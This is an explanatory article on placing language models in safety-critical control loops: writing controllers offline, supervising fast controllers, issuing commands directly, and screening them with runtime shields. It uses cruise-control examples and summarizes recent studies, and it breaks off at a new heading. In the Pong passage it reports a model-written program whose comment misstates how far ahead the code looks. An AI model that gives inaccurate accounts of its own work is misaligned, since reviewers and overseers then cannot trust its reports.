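# Language models in safety-critical control: writing the code offline or deciding at run time

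## Control loops and the places a language model can sit

A controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly decides what the machine should do next. Thermostats and airliner autopilots are examples. Engineers have mostly written controllers by hand, from equations that describe the machine. Recently they have also begun to use large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) dates the surge of interest to 2023. A model can write the controller's program before the machine goes into service and play no part afterwards, or it can stay connected and influence what the machine does while it runs. The two arrangements place different demands on the model's speed, the repeatability of its answers and the people who must approve the result, and these differences matter most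 where a wrong command can injure someone.

### The feedback loop

Adaptive cruise control shows how a controller works. On an open road it holds the car at a set speed, and behind a slower car it holds a chosen distance. A radar, the sensor, measures the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed. The controller computes a correction from the error, which is the difference between the measured and desired distances. The engine and brakes, the actuators, carry out the correction. The distance then changes, the radar measures it again, and the cycle repeats, forming a feedback loop. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list hills, wind, and imprecise models of engines and tires as reasons to measure repeatedly instead of calculating the right throttle position once.

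The desired distance usually grows with speed. Most systems keep a constant time gap, which Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, define as the time before a collision if the car in front stopped dead and the follower kept its speed. ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, recommends gaps from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) gives the rule that its experimenters put into real test cars:

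*a* = 0.3 × (*d* − *T* × *v* − 9.5) + 0.3 × (*u* − *v*)

Here *a* is the commanded acceleration in metres per second squared, *d* the measured spacing in metres, *T* the time gap (1.5 seconds in the experiment), *v* the car's own speed and *u* the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second. The spacing at standstill is 9.5 metres, which looks large because the experimenters measured from the follower's rear axle to the middle of the car in front.

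Suppose the car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car ahead travels at 23 m/s, and the spacing is 45 metres. The desired spacing is 1.5 × 25 + 9.5 = 47 metres, so the car is 2 metres too close. It is also gaining on the car ahead at 2 m/s. The rule gives an acceleration of 0.3 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−2) = −1.2 m/s², which is mild braking.

In a production car, this calculation is only the upper level of control. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*, analyzed Openpilot, an open-source system that overrides the factory cruise control on many ordinary cars, and tested it on a Honda Civic. Every 50 milliseconds, the radar delivers a new measurement and a planner turns it into a target speed or acceleration. A second, low-level controller turns that target into gas and brake percentages every 10 milliseconds. A sluggish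 low-level controller could make speed disturbances grow from car to car even when the planner was sound.

### Control periods and deadlines

The control period is the fixed time between two successive commands from a controller, 10 milliseconds for the gas and brake commands just described. How short it must be depends largely on how quickly the machine can drift from where it should be. Electric current in a motor changes very fast. In *Towards Industrial Application* (Li, Novak and colleagues, 2026), the current on an industrial Danfoss drive settled 1.3 to 1.6 milliseconds after a sudden change in its target. A small drone tilts more slowly but still needs constant correction, and *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (Giacomossi, Tomasic and colleagues, 2026) studies the timing of the software that keeps one level. A controller has more time to correct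 an airliner in cruise. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) uses an open benchmark in which a commanded climb rate may take ten seconds to settle.

Rooms warm and cool much more slowly. Three 2026 papers give control periods for them: *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and ventilation; *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, a study of home heat pumps; and *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a greenhouse design.

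| System and task | Control period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial motor drive, current | 0.1 ms | Li and colleagues |
| Drone, keeping level | 2–5 ms | Giacomossi and colleagues |
| Drone, navigation | 10–20 ms | Giacomossi and colleagues |
| Airliner, airspeed | 10 ms | Bozzano and colleagues |
| Airliner, altitude and climb rate | 20 ms | Bozzano and colleagues |
| Car, gas and brake | 10 ms | Zhou and colleagues |
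| Car, planning the following distance | 50 ms | Zhou and colleagues |
| Large building, heating and ventilation settings | minutes | *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* |
| Home heat pump (simulated) | 15 min | *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* |
| Greenhouse climate | 30 min | *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* |

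The greenhouse's period is 18 million times the motor drive's. "Real time" therefore means little until someone names the machine.

For some of these tasks, a late answer counts as a failure, however good it is. Engineers call these tasks hard real-time, and flight control is the standard example. The average delay is a poor guide to whether such a task will meet its deadlines. Giacomossi and colleagues ran a drone's levelling loop, which has a period of 4 milliseconds, for 10,000 cycles on a small computer under heavy load. Under ordinary Linux scheduling at raised priority, the control task waited 0.14 milliseconds on average before it could start, but the longest wait was 9.4 milliseconds, more than two whole periods. Waits of half a millisecond can already destabilise this loop. A real-time version of Linux, with the task at top real-time priority, cut the longest wait to 0.22 milliseconds.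 The need to meet every deadline is also why engineers care about a program's worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long it can run.

Delay can also cause harm even when no deadline is missed. Korbmacher and colleagues report track tests in which cars on commercial cruise control took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react. In a separate experiment with eight such cars in a row, a 6 mph disturbance at the front grew to 19 mph further back, and the last car slowed so much that its cruise control switched off.

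A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people or do serious damage, regardless of how fast it runs. A chemical reactor may need a new command only once a minute and still be safety-critical, while a fast motor in a packaging machine may damage only packages if it fails. Cruise control is both fast and safety-critical, since it works the brakes at motorway speed.

Before a safety-critical system enters service, an authority or assessor generally has to certify it, which means accepting, on documented evidence, that it is safe enough for its use. The evidence usually starts from a specification of what the program must and must not do. Developers then show which code meets each requirement, which tests or proofs support that, and that the program always finishes in time. They also document how they worked, under standards that differ between cars and aircraft.

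### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text until the sentence, program or number is complete. Each run takes time because the network is large. Even a small language model has billions of adjustable numbers, while the neural network in Li and colleagues' motor controller has 92. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose each move in Atari video games, and a typical move took 1.29 seconds. The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly the draw favours the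 more probable tokens. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, which *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) lists among the main differences between a language model and an ordinary control component.

### Four places for the model

A language model can write the controller's code before deployment, write code during a mission, supervise a conventional controller, or issue the commands itself. Using a model only before deployment is called offline generation. The other three uses are runtime LLM control, because the model's output affects the machine while it operates. To compare all four, take the earlier example of a car travelling at 25 m/s, 45 metres behind another travelling at 23 m/s, and now suppose that rain has just begun to fall.

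#### Author of code before deployment

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) used a model in this way to produce a cruise controller. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, a specification of the inputs (the position and distance of the car ahead, and the controlled car's own motion), the outputs (throttle and brake) and limits such as a maximum acceleration or braking of 5 m/s² outside emergencies. The model wrote the program in C++. A compiler, a code checker and a set of tests rejected faulty versions, and the model tried again, 16.3 times on average over three runs. Versions that passed then drove a simulated car behind a lead car whose behaviour the researchers randomised.

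Only the finished program goes into the car. At the moment in question, it evaluates a rule like the one above and returns −1.2 m/s², and would do so even if the language model no longer existed. The rain can affect the result only if the developers gave the program an input for it.

A language model can write only part of a controller, or set its parameters without writing code. Ahmed and colleagues had a model write the structure of a program and, for simulated walking robots, used an automatic search to choose the numbers. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 set the weights of a small neural network that steers a tractor. GPT-6 Astra filled in 53 of the 253 weights and Claude Fable 5.1 filled in 50, and both left the rest at zero.

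#### Author of code during a mission

Here the model writes a program at run time, after someone gives the machine a new task or condition. Ahmed and colleagues contrast their method with 2023 work by Liang and colleagues, which starts from a command in ordinary language and relies on predefined control primitives (ready-made functions for basic actions).

In the car, the driver might ask for more room because of the rain. The model writes a new planner that increases the time gap from 1.5 to 1.8 seconds over half a minute, and the car switches to it. The first command after the switch is still about −1.2 m/s², because the gap has hardly begun to grow. From then on, the new program runs without the model, as quickly as the old one did. Developers can spend months checking a program written offline, but this one goes into use perhaps a minute after it is written, so any checking has to be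 automatic.

#### Supervisor of a conventional controller

A supervisory model changes the goals or settings of a faster conventional controller, which still issues the commands. Du and Chan describe this as two loops running at different rates. The inner loop runs every few milliseconds with the last settings it received, while the model chooses new ones every few seconds or minutes. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the old settings. New settings are always based on slightly old data, because conditions change while the model generates its answer.

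Suppose the supervisor responds to the rain by setting the time gap to 1.8 seconds at once. The desired spacing jumps from 47 to 54.5 metres, and the next command is 0.3 × (−9.5) + 0.3 × (−2) = −3.45 m/s². The model never touched the brake, yet its new setting nearly tripled the braking. (A practical controller would phase the change in or cap the result.)

At 25 m/s, each tenth of a second added to the time gap changes the command by 0.3 × 25 × 0.1 = 0.75 m/s², so limiting the error in the time gap also limits the error in the command. Du and Chan base their general treatment on this kind of bound. They offer it as a template for designers rather than a theorem, because it holds only if the inner loop tolerates such disturbances and the model's errors stay within limits.

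#### Direct source of commands

In the last arrangement, the model's output is the command. The model may be a text model that receives the three measurements as numbers, or a vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. Du and Chan cite the robot model RT-2 as an example and place it on a sub-second timescale.

In the car, the model takes in the camera picture and generates tokens that the software decodes into a brake percentage. The resulting braking may match −1.2 m/s², or it may be gentler or harsher, since no written rule ties it to the spacing. Rain in the picture can affect it even if nobody planned for rain. The model must produce a new command every control period, and if one comes late, the car has to hold the previous command or fall back on something else. Designers can place a runtime shield, a small checked program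 that blocks or corrects unsafe commands, between the model and the brakes. The shield could apply the distance rule and brake whenever the model's command would leave the car too close.

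## The case for letting the model write the code and then removing it

A language model contains a great deal of knowledge about physics, programming and control, but it responds too slowly for a machine that needs a new command every few milliseconds. Even Du and Chan, who favour keeping a model as a supervisor, accept that it cannot keep up with the fastest control loops. A program that the model has written can run fast enough, and *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) bases its design for a humanoid robot on this difference. Developers who accept the argument use the model once, before deployment, and ship only the program.

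In the cruise controller, the planner computes a new target every 50 milliseconds, or 72,000 times in an hour of driving. Using a language model each time would add a delay and some chance of a bad answer to every decision. Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, give both as reasons to finish using the model before the robot moves. If the model writes the planner beforehand, the developers can throw away a faulty draft.

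Removing the model leaves an ordinary program. Engineers can read it, test it on as many simulated journeys as they like, measure how long it takes to run, and freeze it so that the car runs the version they approved. A trained neural network is also fast, and its developers can freeze it too, but they cannot tell why it issued a particular braking command by reading its weights.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) show the value of reading the code in a study of hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Python programs that chose the thickness reduction, waiting time and rolling speed for each pass in a physics simulator. Over 81 test cases, the best program scored 60.9 on average, compared with 46.7 for a deliberately simple program written by hand. However, it exceeded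 the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, while the handwritten program did so 4 times.

On 42 less familiar cases, the same program got stuck in 5, and the researchers traced one of these failures to a single comparison. The slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm, and the mill could remove at most 3.4 mm in one pass. The program's finishing rule applied only if the thickness still to be removed fitted into one pass, and 3.400015 mm did not. Another rule then requested a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignored because it was below the 1 mm minimum. The slab had not changed, so the program repeated the request until the episode ended. People could find the cause because the code was readable, and a small tolerance in the comparison should fix it.

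Readable programs can perform worse than neural networks. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports a lower average reward for its evolved programs than for neural networks, but argues that the programs are easier to inspect, modify and verify. Such programs can be very short. All of those in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) have fewer than 35 lines.

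### How Code to Control builds a program

Ahmed and colleagues tested the idea on six Atari games, the game Flappy Bird and ten simulated machines, most of them walking or swimming robots. For the games, which offer a handful of possible moves, the model wrote the whole program. The simulated machines need a number for every motor, so the model wrote formulas and an automatic search chose their weights.

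In the games, software turns each screen into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. The prompt describes this format and lists the available moves, but it doesn't include the rules of the game or a demonstration. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a program that takes the object list and returns a move, and the program plays one episode. The model then receives the program, a record of the play and the score, and writes a revision. The cycle runs for 20 episodes, with one model call for each. Every revision starts from the latest program, even if it did badly, but the software stores the best program so far and keeps that one as the final product.

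Pong shows what a useful revision looks like. The player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. One version of the program aimed the paddle at the ball's current height:

target = *ball.y*

It held the paddle still whenever the target was within 8 pixels, and it lost by 8 points. The record of play showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The next version aimed at the height the ball would reach five screen updates later:

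target = *ball.y* + 5 × *ball.dy*

Here *ball.dy* is the number of pixels the ball moves downward per update. The new version also cut the tolerance from 8 pixels to 4, and it won by 18 points.

Suppose the paddle is at height 100, measured in pixels down from the top of the screen, and the ball is at 106, moving down by 3 pixels per update. The old program computes a gap of 6 pixels and does not move the paddle. The new one computes a target of 106 + 15 = 121 and moves the paddle down immediately.

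The model had some help, because the prompt for every game includes a warning that a program reacting to where things are will act too late, along with advice to use velocities. The model turned that general advice into a working rule for this game.

The finished Pong program has about twenty lines, not counting comments, and reading them reveals problems that the score does not. No line handles a ball that will bounce off the top or bottom wall within the next five updates. According to one comment, the program looks about 10 updates ahead, but the code looks 5 ahead. Anyone inspecting such a program has to check the code itself rather than rely on the model's description.

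For the simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed formula:

command = clip(*W* · features, minimum, maximum)

The model writes each feature as a short piece of code that computes a quantity that might matter. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 14 features. They include the forward speed, the tilt of the body, and the sum of the joint angles in the back leg. Two others are waves that can give the legs a rhythm, sin(0.3*t*) and cos(0.15*t*), where *t* counts time steps.

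*W* is a table of weights with one row for each motor and one column for each feature. HalfCheetah has six motors, so the table holds 6 × 14 = 84 weights. The program first rescales each feature by its running average and spread. Otherwise, the same small change to a weight could have a huge effect for one feature and almost none for another, which would hamper the search. To find a motor's command, the program multiplies each rescaled feature by its weight in that motor's row and adds up the results. The clip operation then replaces any command outside the motor's range with the nearest permitted value.

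The distance rule for cruise control has the same form. Its features are the spacing error and the speed difference, and both weights are 0.3. If the car in the earlier example were 20 metres too close instead of 2, the sum would be −6.6 m/s², and a clip would limit the braking to 5 m/s².

Given a sample of what the robot does under random motor commands, the model writes the features. Augmented Random Search then sets the weights by making small random changes to them, running the robot with each change, and shifting the weights in the directions that scored better. The scores never go back to the model. Ahmed and colleagues instead asked for several independent sets of features, using six model calls per robot, fitted weights to each set and kept the best result. In the HalfCheetah program, the search gave most of the weight to features that describe the robot's current state and less to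 the waves, so the robot runs mainly by feedback rather than by replaying a fixed rhythm.

### Scores and decision times

Ahmed and colleagues compared their programs for the Atari games with several alternatives. In ReAct, a language model chooses every move. In WorldCoder, a model writes a simulation of the game, and a planner searches that simulation for good moves. PPO is a standard way to train a neural network by trial and error.

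The programs outscored ReAct and WorldCoder in all six games, as well as PPO when it had 100,000 steps of practice. With 20 million steps, PPO did better in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but the programs still led in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. In Pong the program scored +18, against −17 for ReAct and −19 for WorldCoder. PoE-World, another method that plans with a learned simulation, also scored −17, even though it was the only one given a human demonstration. Finding the Pong program took 7 model calls and 25,312 game steps.

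These scores somewhat overstate how well the method performs. Each run had 20 episodes, and each score is the median of the best episodes from three runs, which partly reflect luck.

The differences in decision time are far larger than luck could explain:

| Method | Median time per decision |
|---|---|
| Program written by the model | 11.4 microseconds |
| Neural network trained with PPO | 76.5 microseconds |
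| Planning with WorldCoder | 46 milliseconds |
| Language model call with ReAct | 1.29 seconds |

The program was about 113,000 times as fast as the model call, and it would use roughly a thousandth of the 10-millisecond period of a car's gas and brake controller. However, the reported times are medians for Python code run on recorded game states, and a hard real-time system needs a bound on the slowest case. Such a bound is hard to establish in Python, partly because Python can pause to reclaim memory. A production controller would probably need the same logic in a language such as C.

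The model's revisions often made the program worse. Of the 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best program already found in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the episode just before. The best program typically appeared in the fifth episode, but in some runs as late as the nineteenth. Every revision was valid Python, and none crashed or returned an impossible move, so only the score distinguished good revisions from bad ones. This strongly supports revising offline, because a bad revision in a simulator only loses a game, whereas a car that switched to each new version as it arrived would have driven with every bad revision.

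In Flappy Bird, the player makes a falling bird flap upwards to pass through gaps between pipes. After 20 model calls, which used 96,000 tokens, the program survived to the researchers' limit of 20,000 steps. ReAct used 44.5 million tokens and passed only 5 pipes, and WorldCoder passed 1. PPO played about as well as the program, but only after 2 million steps of practice, about 93 times as many as the program needed.

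Ahmed and colleagues then changed the physics of the game in eight ways, altering gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed or gap width. The unchanged programs from all three runs survived to the limit under stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game increase in gravity and a narrower gap. Where a program failed, the researchers kept its structure and refitted only its numbers, without calling the model. Refitting restored full survival in three of five cases and improved the other two.

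Refitting the thresholds could not make the program work when gravity was reversed. The program waits when the bird is too high, which is right only if the bird then falls. With gravity pointing up, waiting sends the bird into the ceiling whatever the thresholds, so a person or a model has to rewrite the rule.

The robot comparison includes WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, which both plan with a simulation written by a language model, and CQL, which trains a neural network from recorded data. The table also includes a planner that could use the true simulator. Higher scores are better throughout.

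| Task | Code to Control | Planner with true simulator | CQL | WorldCoder | GIF-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,155.40 | 229.1 | 137.4 | 8.1 | 56.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,958.95 | 893.3 | −1.3 | −69.4 | −87.4 |
| Walker2d | 1,388.54 | 334.7 | 278.0 | 8.5 | 31.9 |
| Swimmer | 320.53 | 317.8 | 28.4 | −18.7 | −11.2 |
| Humanoid | 472.92 | 1,860.7 | 393.3 | 299.2 | 153.9 |
| Ant | 1,003.93 | 1,304.7 | 998.0 | 396.6 | 448.4 |
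| HumanoidStandup | 127,370 | 138,076 | 51,046 | 29,671 | 29,715 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000.00 | 42.5 | 66.7 | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,358.85 | 241.6 | 164.0 | 99.8 | 84.4 |
| Reacher | −9.24 | −6.8 | −11.5 | −8.9 | −7.0 |

The programs beat both planning methods on every task except Reacher, and they beat CQL on all ten. On six tasks they also beat the planner that used the true simulator, which suggests that planning itself, and not just errors in a learned simulation, limited those methods. Ahmed and colleagues did not give every method the same amount of practice in the simulator, so the table is weak evidence about which method learns fastest.

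Some of the high scores also have little to do with walking. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid give a reward for every step the robot stays up. The Humanoid program typically ended 0.44 metres behind its starting point, and the Hopper program covered 1.46 metres in 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah and Swimmer give no such reward, and their programs did move. The HalfCheetah program ran 212.55 metres, at 4.25 m/s. Similarly, a car's cruise controller scored only on avoiding collisions could do well by keeping the car stopped.

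All of this happened in games and simulators that supplied exact positions and speeds. A car's radar readings contain noise, and its tires and brakes never quite match the simulation.

### Programs on physical machines

Choi and colleagues tested their programs on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. GPT-5.4 wrote code that reads the positions of the robot and nearby objects and decides where the robot should walk, how high it should hold its body and where its hands should go. This code ran ten times a second on the physical robot. A neural network that the researchers left unchanged turned those decisions into joint movements. The deployed controller was therefore only partly readable. An engineer could follow the decision to reach for a button, but not how the robot kept its balance while reaching.

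As in the Atari games, picking the best of several programs greatly improved results. Across the simulated tasks, a single generated and refined program succeeded 43.9% of the time on average, while the best of ten succeeded 79.1%. Ten programs cost about $11 in model fees and took a few hours.

The researchers then took the three programs per task with the best simulation results and gave each 15 trials on the robot. The best button program pressed the button in 93.3% of trials, and the best box program lifted the box in 66.7%, though the researchers had added a hint about the box's geometry to the prompt. Another button program had succeeded in 90% of simulated trials but succeeded in only 20% on the robot, because the robot's hand kept stopping a few centimetres short. The simulator did not reproduce this error, so more simulation would not have revealed it. The researchers gave the model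 recordings from the real robot, and after three successful revisions the program reached the button in nine of ten trials.

A developer can also give the model a smaller task than writing the whole controller. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator*, kept an existing controller and had a model write only a short correction to add to its output. Their main test machine was a robot arm driven by air-filled artificial muscles, which are hard to describe with equations. With one joint, the corrections succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 20% when the model had to design the whole adaptive controller. With two joints, the figures were 70% and 0%. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the model only translates a task description into code for a conventional design tool, which builds the controller.

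Some designs that start offline keep using the models once the controller is running. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), models chose and tuned a standard controller for a laboratory machine that moves thin film between rollers, which cut the error in film tension by 55.7%. The design also keeps the models to monitor the machine and propose updates, each of which must pass a simulation before it reaches the hardware.

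Offline generation has also entered commercial engineering. Many factories run on programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a program and set outputs. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA that writes programs for these controllers. The model first looks up the project's existing variables and function blocks so that the new code fits with them. The system then compiles the code and runs it with test inputs. If the code is edited later, the earlier passes no longer count. The finished program is written in Structured Text, a standard language for such controllers, and runs without the model.

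KUKA has built the system into its engineering software, iiQWorks, and the companies have used it on several internal projects. Programming and debugging a typical custom project had taken one engineer about a month, and project reports give an average saving of 45% in engineers' time. That figure doesn't measure how reliably the programs ran afterwards. Each program still has to pass plant-specific tests before it goes into operation, and engineers still lead the commissioning.

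## The case for keeping a model in the loop at run time

A cruise controller written by a language model will keep a 1.5-second gap in a downpour if it has no input for rain, even though the model could have explained why the gap should grow. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, describe a deployed controller as "a fixed artifact in a world that keeps changing." Engineers who want the model's knowledge available while the machine runs can have the model supervise the controller or issue the commands itself.

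### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

Du and Chan argue for using the model to supervise a fast controller. They sort designs by how closely the model is coupled to the machine and find that guarantees weaken as the coupling tightens. Engineers can fully verify code that a model wrote offline, but a model that issues commands directly comes with almost no formal guarantee. When the model acts as a supervisor, the controller keeps the properties engineers have already proved for it, and the model adds an understanding of language and context. In the driving system LanguageMPC, for example, a language model's decisions adjust a controller that plans a short way ahead by solving an optimisation problem. In the robot planner SayCan, the model suggests the next step, and the system checks the suggestion against a learned estimate of what the robot can currently do.

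The mathematics is short, and the cruise controller can stand in for the general machine. Let θ be the setting that the model chooses, here the time gap. Between one answer from the model and the next, the fast controller computes

*a* = κ(*x*, θ)

where *a* is the acceleration command, *x* stands for the latest spacing and speeds, and κ is the fixed rule. The measurements *x* change every 50 milliseconds, while θ stays the same until the model answers again.

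Now suppose that θ* is the best time gap for the conditions. The model's answer is

θ = θ* + δ

where δ is its error, whatever the cause. A misread weather report and an invented fact both count. If changing the setting by one unit never changes the command by more than some number *L*, then

error in the command ≤ *L* × |δ|

For the cruise rule at 25 m/s, *L* is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. If the wet road requires a gap of 1.8 seconds and the model outputs 1.6, the 0.2-second error can change the command by at most 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 m/s². In the earlier example, with the car 45 metres behind another travelling at 23 m/s, the controller brakes at 1.95 m/s² instead of 3.45.

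The remaining step requires the fast controller to be input-to-state stable, meaning that the effects of old disturbances die away and a continuing disturbance of limited size pushes the system only a limited distance off target. The cruise rule meets both conditions. If the car ahead holds 23 m/s, leftover spacing errors almost vanish within about ten seconds. With the mistaken time gap, the car settles 46.3 metres behind instead of 50.9, a lasting error of 4.6 metres too close. Half the mistake would have left it 2.3 metres too close.

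Waiting between calls adds further error. If steadily heavier rain raises the best gap by 0.1 seconds per minute and the model answers every two minutes, the setting can end up 0.2 seconds too short before the next answer, even if each answer was perfect when the model gave it. The final bound therefore depends on both the size of the model's mistakes and the time between its answers.

Du and Chan call this result a design template rather than a theorem because of the two conditions mentioned earlier. Control engineers can often prove that a fast loop tolerates disturbances, but proving that a language model's errors stay within limits is much harder.

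### Whether the model's error has a bound

Du and Chan assume that, for any ε, the probability of the model's error exceeding ε is at most β(ε). To use this assumption, an engineer needs actual numbers, for example that the model gets the time gap wrong by more than 0.3 seconds in fewer than one answer in 100,000. Nobody can supply such numbers in general. A language model can be confident and wrong, so its token probabilities do not show how often it errs. Du and Chan concede that the error "is not yet a bounded disturbance" and treat finding a bound as the most important open theoretical problem in the field.

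One partial remedy is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses test cases with known answers to measure how often a model's shortlist contains the right answer. A robot can then ask a person for help whenever the shortlist has more than one entry. But the method guarantees that rate only on average over situations similar to the test cases, and a freak storm may not resemble any of them.

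Engineers can also bound the error by having software reject any setting outside a permitted range. If the range runs from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, as in the cruise-control standard, the error cannot exceed 1.4 seconds whatever the model outputs. But 7.5 × 1.4 is 10.5 m/s², which is more than full braking in an ordinary car, so the bound is correct but useless.

A range of 1.5 to 1.8 seconds brings the figure down to 2.25 m/s², and phasing in each change would reduce it further. The range also prevents the model from choosing a shorter gap than the original program would have kept, but the model can now do little except lengthen the gap slightly. With any supervisor, a narrower range gives a stronger guarantee and leaves less for the model to contribute.

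The type of setting the supervisor changes also matters. An error in the time gap moves the target, which shifts the command by a limited amount. Suppose the supervisor could also change the two gains in the cruise rule, both 0.3, and changed the first to −0.3. The car would then speed up whenever it was too close. The error in the command would be 0.6 times the spacing error, so it would grow as the car closed in, and no fixed *L* would cover it. Switching between modes, such as following and overtaking, can make the command jump in a similar way. Du and Chan include gains and modes among the settings a supervisor might change, but report that hardly anyone has analysed whether systems stay stable when a language model triggers such switches. Their argument is much more convincing when the supervisor sets only a few targets within narrow limits.

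Experiments also support using language models as supervisors. Researchers at Anthropic connected language models to robots in several ways. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a previously trained controller. This is a reason to leave fast control to a separate system, even where proofs of safety aren't required.

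### Shields that check every action

If a designer wants the model to propose individual actions and not just settings, a runtime shield, the small checked program introduced earlier, can screen each command before it reaches the machine. One way to build the shield is with a control barrier function, a formula for the remaining safety margin. Such a shield allows only commands that keep the margin from shrinking too quickly and replaces any other command with the nearest permitted one.

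For the cruise controller, suppose the time gap must never fall below 0.8 seconds. The margin in metres is

*h* = *d* − 9.5 − 0.8 × *v*

At a spacing of 45 metres and a speed of 25 m/s, *h* is 15.5 metres. Suppose also that the margin may shrink by at most a fifth of its current size per second. The margin changes at a rate of (*u* − *v*) − 0.8 × *a*, where *u* is the speed of the car ahead, so the condition becomes

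*a* ≤ (*u* − *v* + 0.2 × *h*) / 0.8

With the car ahead at 23 m/s, the limit is (−2 + 3.1) / 0.8, or about 1.4 m/s². If the model outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the shield reduces it to 1.4. If the model outputs braking, the shield leaves it unchanged. At a spacing of 32 metres, the margin is 2.5 metres and the limit is about −1.9 m/s², so the car brakes at least that hard whatever the model outputs.

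In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) built a different type of shield, for rules about discrete choices and sequences of events, and tested it on simulated four-legged robots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated each English command, such as an instruction to trot slowly and turn left, into 17 bits that encode the gait, a speed level from 0 to 15, the pattern of feet on the ground, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, slope, wind, battery level and distance to obstacles.

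The researchers wrote the safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always or eventually. One rule is

always (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

Other rules forbid galloping on steep slopes and jumping when the battery is low. After an outside disturbance such as a push, the robot must eventually switch to walking.

A tool computes the shield before the robot moves. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment can choose any sensor readings the designers consider possible, the robot responds with an action, and the robot loses if it breaks a rule. If the robot has a strategy that never loses, the tool stores it as a table of states and responses. The states keep track of earlier steps, which the shield needs for rules such as stopping after several steps of slipping. While the robot runs, the shield looks up the current state, the readings and the model's proposal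 in the table. A proposal of speed 5 on slippery ground fails the rule above, so the shield substitutes an action that satisfies it.

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 randomised scenarios on each of four simulated robots. Each scenario lasted 20 seconds, with 50 actions per second.

| Source of the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
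| A Claude planner | 560 | 0 |
| A Claude planner that received explanations of the shield's corrections | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, the robots broke a rule about once per scenario. Explanations helped the planner, and in a separate test with longer runs they reduced its repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, but they never eliminated them. Commands that had nothing to do with walking, such as "Show us how nervous you are," led to 123 unsafe events without the shield and none with it. In this test, the shield reduced the robots' average speed by about a third, from 10.95 to 7.08.

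The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per action, out of a control period of 20 milliseconds, which is plausible for a table lookup. Rodríguez and Sánchez also report 3.6 milliseconds for the language model's translation, but they do not explain how Claude could answer so fast. A typical call in the Atari experiments described earlier took 1.29 seconds. The figure for the complete system needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

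The zeros in the table are not very surprising, because the tool constructs the shield so that it cannot pass an action that breaks a rule, and the simulator supplied exact sensor readings. A physical robot might mistake ice for dry concrete, and its shield would then allow full speed. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the surroundings, for instance that the measured slope changes by no more than two units between readings.

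Even a perfect shield cannot ensure that the robot finishes its task, because a robot that never leaves its starting point also never gallops down a slope or hits a wall. Rodríguez and Sánchez considered computing the whole controller from rules, which might have solved this, but rejected the idea because temporal rules are a poor way to express goals such as taking an efficient route or completing a job. A realistic description of the terrain would also have made the computation too large. The robot therefore depends on the model to make progress. If the model keeps proposing unsafe actions, the shield will keep replacing them, and the robot may get nowhere. Stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous, so a car's shield would also need a rule about when to stop.

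### Handing over to a simpler controller

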